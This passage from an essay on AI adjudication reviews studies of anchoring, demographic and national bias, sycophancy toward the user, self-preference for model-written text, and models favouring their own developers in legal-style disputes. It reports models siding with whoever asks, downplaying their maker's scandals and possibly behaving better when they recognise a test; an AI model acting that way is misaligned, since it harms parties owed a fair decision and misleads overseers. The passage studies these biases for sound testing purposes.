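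An earlier judgment about the same case can be a stronger anchor than a roll of the dice. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, they described the text as a revision and added an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

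The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. In a closer analysis of one text, GPT-4.1's response was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have treated any earlier score as a sign that the text had failed before, which is a reasonable inference in practice. The models had no information showing that the scores were random.

A second experiment used decisions with a known right answer. GPT-4.1 classified messages under a company's content rules, with or without seeing an earlier system's wrong label. It corrected 22% of the earlier system's errors when it did not see the label and 11% when it did. In a separate set of messages, GPT-4.1 classified 167 correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong answer on 17 of them when the prompt included the wrong label.

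The note from the card issuer's first reviewer could have the same effect on the dispute over the boots. That reviewer may have seen less evidence than the adjudicator has now, and the customer is entitled to a fresh decision. A draft award can also anchor the human who reviews it.

### Keeping the material out

Courts deal with such material mainly by keeping it from whoever decides the case. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Under other rules, a party can't use the other side's settlement offer to prove what a claim is worth, or the fact that someone has liability insurance to prove that they were careless.

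These rules work best with a jury, which needn't hear what the judge has excluded. A judge who decides alone has often read a document before ruling it inadmissible, and then has to disregard it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that many judges could not do this. Conversations protected by legal privilege and demands made in settlement talks, for example, influenced their decisions even though they knew this information was inadmissible. They were better at disregarding some other information, such as a confession the police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer.

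Telling a model to disregard something is no more dependable. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a warning that earlier scores must not influence the judgment. The warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy in the classification task, but when GPT-4.1 scored a text, the drop stayed about as large as before. Asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the irrelevant material.

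An AI procedure can do this by separating the filtering from the decision. In one session, a model reads the full submissions and lists the passages it proposes to remove, with reasons. Both parties can object, and a human rules on the objections. The deciding model then receives only the cleaned file, in a new session. A court could divide the work between two judges in the same way, but this would rarely be worth the expense for a small claim.

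In that dispute, the filter would remove the mention of the funeral and the first reviewer's conclusion. If the reviewer had also phoned the courier and learned that the driver went to the wrong street, the filter would have to keep that fact. It must therefore work on individual statements rather than whole documents.

Some facts are needed to decide one question in a case but could prejudice the decision on another. The injured passenger's disfigurement matters to the size of her award but not to where the accident happened or where the parties lived. Courts can avoid this prejudice by trying the questions separately, and an AI judge could do the same with little extra effort. It could choose the applicable law in one session without the medical details, and assess the damages in another session with them. Testing the two Llama models this way on the car accident case would show whether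 the description of the injuries makes them avoid the cap.

The filter can favor one side. People without lawyers are more likely to mix evidence with anger and personal history, so a crude filter would cut more from their statements, possibly including some of the evidence. Cutting too much also creates a legal risk, because under the Federal Arbitration Act a court can set aside an award if the arbitrators refused to hear material evidence. The institution should record every deletion and compare how much the filter removes from each side. When the parties disagree about a passage, the institution can also run the case with and without it in separate sessions, repeating each version several times to allow for noise. If the winner changes, a human should decide whether the passage is evidence before either result counts.

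## Who the parties are

A filter can remove the mention of the funeral from the customer's statement, but her name is harder to remove because it also appears on the order, the card statement and the parcel log. A model may infer her sex and origin from her name, her income from her address, and her schooling from her spelling. The shop's name may reveal whether it is a national chain or one person with a website.

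Facts about the parties can influence a decision without any hostility toward them. A language model learns which words tend to occur together, including words for kinds of people and words for outcomes. In China, for instance, higher courts try the more serious crimes, so a model trained on Chinese judgments may add months to a sentence merely because the case file mentions a higher court.

The law sometimes makes a party's identity relevant to the decision. German courts base many fines on the offender's daily income, so wealth affects the amount but not the finding of guilt. Courts in many countries interpret unclear standard terms against the business that wrote them. In the dispute over the boots, the shop's status as a business may affect who has to prove delivery, but not whether the courier went to the right street. A tester has to decide separately for each question whether a party's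 identity is relevant.

### 65 attributes in Chinese criminal cases

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests 65 attributes using JudiFair, a dataset built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The attributes have 161 possible values between them, and each value is written as a sentence, such as "Defendant is female." Many are traits of the defendant or the victim, such as ethnicity, religion and savings. Others describe the judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer, or circumstances such as the season of the crime. Combining every judgment with every value gives 177,100 versions.

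Hu and colleagues excluded crimes where the law makes an attribute relevant. They didn't vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, for example, because the offence can depend on holding public office. Each model played a Chinese judge and returned a crime and a sentence in months, without reasons.

The first of the three measures, inconsistency, is the share of files in which the output changes when one attribute changes. It resembles a flip rate but also counts small changes, such as a prison sentence of 37 months instead of 36. At temperature zero, the median inconsistency across the 15 models tested was 17%, and the range was 7.5% to 59%. These figures include run-to-run noise, so they don't show how much the attributes mattered.

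The second measure, bias, asks whether sentences move in a consistent direction. If S is the sentence in months for judgment i with attribute value v, the model for the estimate is

ln(S + 1) = βᵢ + αᵥ + error

The term βᵢ accounts for everything particular to the judgment, so αᵥ measures the difference between versions of the same case. An α of 0.10 means the attribute lengthens sentences by about 10.5%.

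The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, shows whether the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence was 150 months for both sexes, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased, but its errors are balanced because it is off by 50 months for both sexes.

Each model went through 96 comparisons, because one value of each attribute served as the reference. At Hu and colleagues' 10% threshold, chance alone would make about ten of these look significant. The models showed significant effects for between 12 and 39 of the 65 attributes. Only LFM 40B, with 12, was within the range of chance, so the other 14 models had systematic biases. Imbalanced inaccuracy was also significant in 14 of the 15 models.

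Most of the significant effects changed the length of the sentence by between 1% and 14%, and their direction depended on the model. Mistral NeMo's sentences were about 12% shorter for a defendant with no savings than for one with a million yuan, while LFM 7B's were about 8% longer. Sentences were usually longer when the defendant had been detained before trial or a higher court heard the case, as expected if the models had learned which cases tend to be serious.

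Hu and colleagues say that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, and give leniency towards women as an example. Their detailed results don't support this well. Three models favoured women, including GLM 4, which gave them sentences about 3% shorter, but at least six gave women longer sentences, including Gemini Flash 1.5 (11% longer). Most of the models with an ethnicity effect gave minority defendants shorter sentences, although Yue Hou and Rory Truex (2022) found discrimination against minorities in Chinese courts. China has had an official policy of leniency towards minority offenders since the 1980s, so some models may have learned the policy rather than how courts actually sentence.

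The models that came closer to the real sentences showed more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model which learns the patterns in real judgments also learns their inequities, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the size of a model's errors and the number of attributes with a significant effect is −0.70. Without LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biases, the correlation weakens to −0.42 and is no longer significant (p is about 0.14). Noise could also produce such a correlation, because erratic answers increase a model's errors and make its small biases harder to detect. The more accurate models were also accurate only relative to the others, since the average error was more than five years.

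JudiFair tests models on criminal sentencing, where the state is always on one side, so it can't show whether a model would favour one private party over another. The models it tested date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most were small or mid-sized and don't reason before answering.

### Names and yes-or-no decisions

A later study, *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), found much weaker effects. Basu and Chakraborty gave 11 models pairs of short cases from ten fields, such as hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. The cases in each pair differed in one of three ways: a person's name or demographic group, the prestige of a source (authority), or the wording of the same facts (framing). The models chose from a short list of outcomes. In a drug possession case, for instance, they could recommend diversion, probation or prison for a defendant named "James Smith"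 or "Jamal Washington".

| Field | Demographic flips | Authority flips | Framing flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Merits of a legal case | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Average without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing matter more than demographics. Much of that difference comes from finance, where some of the authority edits arguably changed the evidence. One replaced a top bank analyst's share recommendation with a blogger's, and an investor could reasonably give the analyst's more weight. In criminal justice the order is reversed, although each rate represents only two to four flips. Basu and Chakraborty describe these rates as near zero, but the demographic rate is above the average for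 all fields.

When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. None of the flip rates for demographic changes exceeded this baseline.

### Why the two studies disagree

A sentence in months can show differences that a choice between three outcomes doesn't. If changing the defendant's sex lengthens a 36-month sentence by 11%, to about 40 months, JudiFair counts the difference towards bias. In the other study, the outcome would be "prison" in both versions, so the difference wouldn't show.

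The studies also differ in statistical power. JudiFair gave each model up to 1,100 judgments for every attribute. Basu and Chakraborty gave each model ten pairs for each field and type of edit. If a model's true flip rate were 3%, ten pairs would contain no flips about 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had no demographic flips in its 100 pairs across all fields, but its true rate could still be almost 4%.

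Newer models may be less biased too. Basu and Chakraborty ran their tests in February 2026, a year or more after the release of every model in JudiFair. Hu and colleagues found no improvement with release date, but the models they tested came out within about a year of each other. Only one model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, seems to appear in both studies. It had significant effects for 19 attributes in JudiFair but flipped on only 2% of Basu and Chakraborty's demographic pairs, so the difference between the tests probably explains at least part of the gap.

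The edits also differ. Any case file includes names, but a separate sentence about the defendant's sexual orientation may lead the model to treat that fact as relevant, since people rarely put a fact in a case file for no reason.

Realistic files may also raise the flip rate. Basu and Chakraborty wrote another 200 pairs using the charges, ages and earlier offences in real US defendants' records. GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5% of these when the name or race changed, compared with 2% of the invented cases across all fields. The plausible range for the higher figure (4.6% to 12%) includes the 5% noise rate, so these flips may be noise rather than an effect of name or race.

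The two studies suggest that a current model will seldom change a clear yes-or-no decision because of a party's name, but may still change an amount. An institution that uses an AI judge to set damages should therefore test whether swapping the parties' names changes the amount, even if it never changes the winner.

### Jurors with a background of their own

The model had no stated identity in these tests, but *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) gave it the identity of a juror. Another model, GPT-5.4, wrote 500 disputed criminal cases and profiles of 12 jurors, each with an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Every case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who contradicted it. Each defendant had a score on the same scale, which indicated which jurors were likely to sympathise with them. Twenty models then played the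 jurors and decided the cases with and without an emotional statement by the defendant. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design implies 480,000.

Wu multiplied the juror's and defendant's scores to measure how well they matched, so the result is positive when both lean the same way. For most models, a better match made the statement significantly more helpful to the defendant, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Even without a statement, jurors tended to be more lenient towards stereotypical defendants whose backgrounds suited their ideology and harsher towards those whose backgrounds didn't.

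The statements often backfired, increasing the average severity of the verdict in 15 of the 20 models, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Between 68% and 86% of individual verdicts did not change in severity. In a small comparison with 12 people and 25 of the cases, the statements also made human verdicts slightly harsher.

This is weak evidence about whether an ordinary AI judge is partial. Each model's instructions included the words "role background may affect your decision", so a model that favoured similar defendants was playing the role it had been given. The results from the 12 people can't confirm the effect of matching either, because nearly all of them were politically moderate. The study does show that a persona can make a model partial, which matters to anyone who would have an AI judge decide "as a local businessman" or "as a working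 mother".

There is some evidence from real juries that jurors' backgrounds matter. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012) studied felony trials in Florida, where the jury pool varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to the cases. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

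### Consumers and companies

People may treat a company differently because it is rich, or because it is a company. Robert MacCoun (1996) separated these two reasons in experiments with mock jurors, who treated a corporation more harshly than a wealthy individual accused of the same thing. Wealth made little difference. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, models awarded more against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one. That experiment can't separate the two reasons, because both defendants were companies and prestige usually suggests wealth.

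A consumer's status can affect the result too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite US consumers' complaints against financial companies in the styles of different social groups, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied with the education and social class that the style suggested.

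For Jev, the system that returns probabilities, Priest estimates that class-related social style accounted for only 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from causes such as which model did the rewriting, the exact paraphrase, the order of the options and noise. A customer who writes informally may therefore face a small consistent disadvantage and a larger random one.

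None of these experiments swaps the consumer and the company while keeping the evidence the same. That would be difficult because the law often gives them different duties, so the correct result might change too. A cleaner edit would change the shop from a national chain to a family firm, or make the buyer of the boots another company under the same terms of sale. The company may also be a repeat player or the model's paying user, and a tester would have to keep those advantages out of the comparison.

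### States

The parties are easier to swap when they are states. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law against another, for instance by attacking it. They then swapped the aggressor and the victim and left the other facts unchanged. Seven open models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity and defend each side, which produced 5,600 pairs of prompts. Another model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally it treated the two countries.

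All seven models treated rivals such as Russia and Ukraine less evenly than invented countries or uncontroversial pairs such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the opening sentence without exchanging the countries. For the rivals, exchanging the countries added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording.

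Some of the unequal treatment came from models rejecting a scenario as untrue for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22% of the pairs of rivals, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14%. Both were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. If a model rejected the agreed facts in a real dispute only when one particular state was accused, it would in effect shift the burden of proof.

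The score measures the language and reasoning of a legal analysis, so it doesn't measure how often a state would lose a case because of its name. Swapping two countries can also change which law applies. For example, Ukraine has joined the International Criminal Court and Russia hasn't, which can affect whether the court may try a crime, but not whether the act was criminal.

Other tests come closer to asking a model to take sides. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and telling them to be unbiased had little effect. Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch (2024) asked models, in the claimants' languages, which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and the answer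 often depended on the language used. An international tribunal that relied on such a model would also have to test whether the language of the proceedings, which should be irrelevant, affected the model's decisions.

Human judges are an imperfect standard of neutrality in such disputes. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo (2005) examined votes at the International Court of Justice, which decides cases between states. Judges favoured the states that had appointed them and states about as wealthy as their own. Judges weren't randomly assigned to cases, but all the judges on a case vote on the same dispute, so differences in the merits between cases can't explain why they disagree.

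### Judges and their own groups

Many ordinary courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can attribute consistent differences in rulings to the judges, much as the Philadelphia study could with lawyers.

Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman (2011) used this method on Israeli small claims courts, which hear disputes much like the one over the boots. Between 2000 and 2004, a claim was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge, Jewish or Arab, belonged to the same group as the claimant. The bias was stronger where more terrorism had occurred near the court in the preceding year. The overall effect is far larger than the demographic effects in the tests of newer models, though it comes from a period of violent conflict.

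Elliott Ash and colleagues conducted a much larger study of more than five million Indian criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, in which judges were assigned almost at random. Defendants did no better before a judge of their own sex or religion, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of the size found in most earlier studies. Judges showed some favouritism toward defendants who shared their surname, a rough sign of caste, but only when the surname was rare.

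A study that finds no in-group bias doesn't establish that the judges are impartial. Suppose Hindu and Muslim judges both convict 20% of Hindu defendants and 25% of equally guilty Muslim defendants. Every judge treats Muslim defendants worse, but having a Muslim judge doesn't help them, so the measured in-group bias is zero. Researchers can use random assignment to measure differences between judges, but not to detect a prejudice all the judges share. For the same reason, David Abrams, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2012) could show that the gap in imprisonment rates between Black and white defendants in Chicago's courts varied from judge to judge, but not what the gap would have been without bias.

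An experiment can detect a shared prejudice, because the researcher knows the cases are identical. Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues (2009) gave 133 US trial judges hypothetical cases and a test of how quickly they associated Black and white faces with good and bad words. Most of the white judges associated white faces more readily with good words. But when a case stated the defendant's race, the white judges convicted Black and white defendants at similar rates, while the Black judges were less willing to convict the Black defendant. When the researchers instead flashed words associated with Black Americans too briefly to read consciously, the words had no overall effect, but judges with a stronger preference for white faces tended to be harsher. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that judges can compensate for a bias when they are aware of the risk and motivated to avoid it. The judges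 knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The same doubt applies to AI models. Swapping "James Smith" for "Jamal Washington" is a familiar test of racial bias, and a model may have learned to pass it without becoming impartial towards people whose background shows only in their address or grammar. Testers should use indirect cues as well as names.

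Replacing many judges with one model also changes who bears the effect of a bias. In the Israeli courts, a claimant might draw a judge from either group. With a single model, everyone who shares the disfavoured feature faces the same disadvantage in every case, and transferring the case to another courtroom doesn't help. A bias that lowered their chance of winning by two percentage points would be much smaller than the Israeli figure, but over 100,000 claims it would turn about 2,000 wins into losses.

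## When one party is the AI's user, co-author or maker

An arbitrator deciding a customer's complaint against a shop would have to tell the customer if they had advised the shop, written its reply or owned shares in it. An AI judge can have a similar tie to a party without either side noticing. The person typing the question may be a party, the same model may have drafted one side's statement, or the company that built the model may have an interest in the result.

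### The user's side of the story

Sycophancy becomes partiality when a model's user is a party to the dispute. For example, if a customer and a shop agreed to accept a chatbot's verdict and the customer typed the question, the chatbot could favor the customer.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how being the user affects a model's verdict. They used 60 everyday disputes, such as those over an overhanging tree, a loan or custody of a child. Each dispute had one set of facts and a first-person account from each party. Every prompt contained both full accounts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". They varied which party was the user and which account came first, giving four prompts per dispute and 240 in total.

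The results are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to the two sides. Moving the user's label from one party to the other shifted the log-odds by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. If a model is evenly divided on the merits and the label moves it equally far in each direction, a shift of 9.34 puts it 4.67 on the user's side of even, or odds of about 107 to 1. For Qwen, the odds would be about 3,100 to 1. The label changes the winner only where the merits favour one side by less than these odds, so the shift doesn't measure how often the decision changes. But few disputes are clear enough for the merits to outweigh an effect this large.

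Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, which an average would hide. Both models still had a significant lean when asked to ignore who the user was. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected its lean and moved it 5.94 against the user. A party who adds "be honest, don't just agree with me" may therefore hurt her own case.

### Telling both sides they are right

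Tests of models newer than those two mostly use ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) that draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the benchmark includes 1,591 posts whose writers the forum cleared, each paired with a version told by the other party. A model that clears whoever is asking will find neither party at fault.

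Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to four models through both the API, which lets programs send requests directly, and the public app or website. The table shows how often each model told both parties that they were not at fault.

| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
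| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Apps add instructions and other features, but the study can't show which of them matter. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the apps and the API, because three separate runs through the apps gave nearly the same rates. An institution that tests a model through the API therefore learns little about how it will behave when an arbitrator pastes the case file into an app.

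These figures probably overstate how partial the models would be in a proper hearing. The model reads only one account at a time and must answer "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that thinks nobody is to blame has to answer "not at fault" both times. A lenient judge that didn't favor the user would also get a high score. Christian and Mazor's design avoids both problems because it gives the model both accounts and makes it choose between them.

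AI systems seem to favor their user more as a conversation goes on. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) gave models romantic conflicts told from either side. The gap between their answers to the two sides was modest at first and grew in the follow-ups. Endorsement of the user's moral position rose much less in Gemini 3 Flash than in GPT-5 Mini.

### What a neutral prompt removes

The obvious remedy is to present the dispute as one between two strangers. Training on people's ratings can reward a model for agreeing with the user, and this framing doesn't tell the model which party is the user.

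In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026), seven models commented on 200 posts from the same forum, first as the story of an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. When the writer became the user, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments disappeared. Changes in the other direction were rare. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the narrator version asked for an evaluation, and a chatbot that receives a story without a question may simply sympathise. Claude also found fault with 94% of the narrators, and the harsher answer isn't always the right one.

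The share of withheld criticism rose further when the background instructions described the user's mood, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Claude reacted little to these descriptions, but its share rose by 16 points when the user mentioned distress in the conversation itself. A customer who talks about her father's funeral before asking for a verdict could benefit both as a sympathetic party and as a distressed user.

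Models may sometimes agree with users because they treat the user's word as stronger evidence than it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, models sided with the source more often than with the user. In a delivery dispute, the courier's record might therefore outweigh the customer's word even in the customer's own chat. Even when the prompt is neutral, a party can still make its assertions look as if they come from a reliable source.

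A neutral prompt also fails if the model has other information that identifies the asker. Many chatbots store a profile of the user from earlier conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test how such context affected models' answers to requests for personal advice. Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT-5.1. If the shop's manager types a neutral question into an account he has used for a year, the profile may still reveal which side he is on.

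An AI that decides disputes has a user even when none of the parties is using it. In the AAA's process, the human arbitrator comments on the system's analysis before the system drafts the award. If those comments reveal a first impression, a sycophantic model may write a reasoned draft that supports it, and the arbitrator may mistake the draft for independent confirmation. This is the same tendency to agree with the user, though the studies above didn't test it with arbitrators.

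Being the AI's user does not affect the decision if moving the user label from one party to the other changes the winner no more often than repeating the same prompt does. A party can check this on closed disputes before agreeing to the AI judge. It should run each dispute with each party labeled as the user and with the parties in both orders, using the same app and kind of account that will decide the real case. Even if the winner never changed in sixty disputes, the true rate of change could still be almost 5%. If an institution runs the system, the party should also ask for the wording of the prompt and whether memory is switched on.

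### When a model wrote one side's statement

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text that it, or a similar model, wrote. If a shop drafts its reply to a customer's complaint with the same model that later decides the case, the model may favour that reply over the complaint the customer wrote without AI. Both parties may be unaware that the model is the same, because drafting tools and dispute platforms often don't disclose which model they use.

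A high win rate for a model's own text proves little, since the text may be better. Suppose judges A and B each choose between statements by a person and statements by one of the two models. Judge A picks A's statements 80% of the time and B's 60%, which looks like self-preference. But judge B picks A's statements 75% of the time and its own 55%. Both judges put A's writing 20 points ahead, so A is simply the better writer in their eyes. If c(J, W) is how often judge J chooses writer W's statements, the premium for a judge's own writing is

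½ × [c(A, A) − c(A, B) − c(B, A) + c(B, B)]

This is zero here, but it would be 5 points if judge B picked its own statements 65% of the time. The formula cancels out differences in how well the models write and in how readily the judges choose model-written text.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which models chose between human and AI writing. It found no premium, although the data would very probably have revealed a premium of 5 points. Instead, the models all favored AI prose in general. All five judges picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The author discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, and the AI writing came from old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

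Newer work does find that AI judges favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The difference remained after adjusting for presentation order and for how generously each judge scored. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the models' names would not have helped.

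If the name isn't the cause, familiarity might be, since a model finds its own phrasing easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that the judge found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable texts, self-preference was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for medical answers, on a measure where 1 means none. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) raise the possibility that a model considers a certain style good and therefore also writes in it. This would still disadvantage the customer, even though it would be taste rather than favouritism.

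Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models score selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, attached different model names to answers that all came from one model. Anthropic's coding agent scored answers higher when they carried an Anthropic model's name than when they carried an OpenAI model's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Hiding the labels would therefore remove the bias in these two experiments,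 though not in the medical one.

Whether a judge prefers its own text or AI text in general matters when both parties use AI, but it hardly matters to a customer who writes her own complaint. Using a judge from a different company would remove the preference for its own text but not a general preference for AI text, and the company's name is a poor guide to how different two models are. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that judges also favour models that behave like them.

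None of these experiments used legal submissions, so a party would have to run its own. It can take statements written by people and have both the judge's model and an unrelated model rewrite them without adding facts. The AI judge and an outside judge then compare each version with the same opposing statement. If the AI judge favours its own model's rewrites over the unrelated model's by no more than the outside judge does, the test shows no advantage from sharing the judge's model. The test should also include the original statements, to show how much a party loses by not using AI. Some of that loss may be deserved if the rewrite explains the evidence better, so a person should read the cases in which rewriting changed the winner.

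### When the developer has a stake

OpenAI is a defendant in many lawsuits, and a judge's assistant or an arbitrator could easily ask ChatGPT about one of them. A developer may also have a stake in a lawsuit between other parties, for example if it supplies the company being sued, competes with that company, or has a business to which the ruling will apply.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' scandals. Following a plan they had registered in advance, they had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Their measure, much like the formula above, accounts for how each model treats other companies and how other models treat the same story. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek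 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable lean.

At all four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest models did so least, either because they are fairer or because they are better at recognising a test. A keyword search found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was genuine in about 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. Such doubt would in effect raise the burden of proof for anyone suing the maker, just as models raise it for a particular state's accusers when they reject agreed facts only in cases against that state.

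Two of the Claude models sometimes disclosed their tie to Anthropic, which no other model did. Claude Opus 4.7 once declined to say whether a user should boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest". A human judge would do something similar, but the models did this too rarely to be relied on.

Betley and colleagues found a similar bias in forecasts. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the investment was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed the tests mainly on Claude models, so they warn against using the tests to rank companies.

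A model's preference for itself may depend on whether its instructions identify it. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o, accessed through the API, showed no preference for its own name until a line in its instructions identified it as ChatGPT. Identifying it as a rival's model reversed the preference. In ratings of job applicants and software, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% when also instructed to be neutral. A tester who leaves out the product's own instructions could therefore miss the preference completely.

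A model may also favour its maker only when it works in several steps. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured whether coding models favour their own company's services. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards its own company was −4.5 percentage points when it answered directly and +16.3 when it worked as an agent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were +0.5 and +6.9. Choosing a cloud service is very different from deciding a lawsuit, but arbitration systems that split a case into steps should be tested as a whole.

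There is little evidence on adjudication itself, and none of these studies had a model decide a dispute in which its maker was a party. In the closest check, by Finke and Casper, models graded the answers about the news stories and showed no bias when the story concerned their own maker. This is only mildly reassuring, because the graders had to describe how favourable an answer was, and describing it wrongly would not obviously have helped their maker.

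A party can test whether a model favors its developer by replacing the developer's name with a rival's throughout a set of invented disputes, including in the exhibits. Because well-known companies have different reputations, the party should also run both versions through a model from a company with no stake and compare how much each model's decisions change. If the developer's name helps it no more with its own model than with the outside one, the test has found no measurable favoritism. Passing the test doesn't make the model acceptable, though. In *Dimes*, the Lord Chancellor's shares in one of the parties were enough to set aside his decision without any proof that they had influenced him, and a customer suing OpenAI could fairly object to an OpenAI judge even if it showed no bias in testing. Before running any test, a party should ask who built the underlying model and who profits from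 the result.

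## Choosing the adjudicator: appointment, disclosure and challenge

A company that writes an AI judge into its standard terms chooses the adjudicator for every customer who later complains. The company can benefit from this even without a stake in the AI's developer, because if two models decide the same cases differently, it can choose the one that rules in its favor more often.

### Three models and 99 disputes

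In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean tested how much the choice of model matters. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, an online service where randomly selected community members act as jurors. The models received 99 of these cases and the same decision rules as the jurors.

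ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to what the jurors had decided. The newer Opus 4.8 then decided the same cases and agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88. Of the 11 decisions that changed, 10 favoured the company and one the customer, so customers won 5 cases instead of 14.

Ast and his colleagues report no repeat runs, so noise may account for some of the changes. Noise is unlikely to explain their direction, because noise alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 only about 1.2% of the time.

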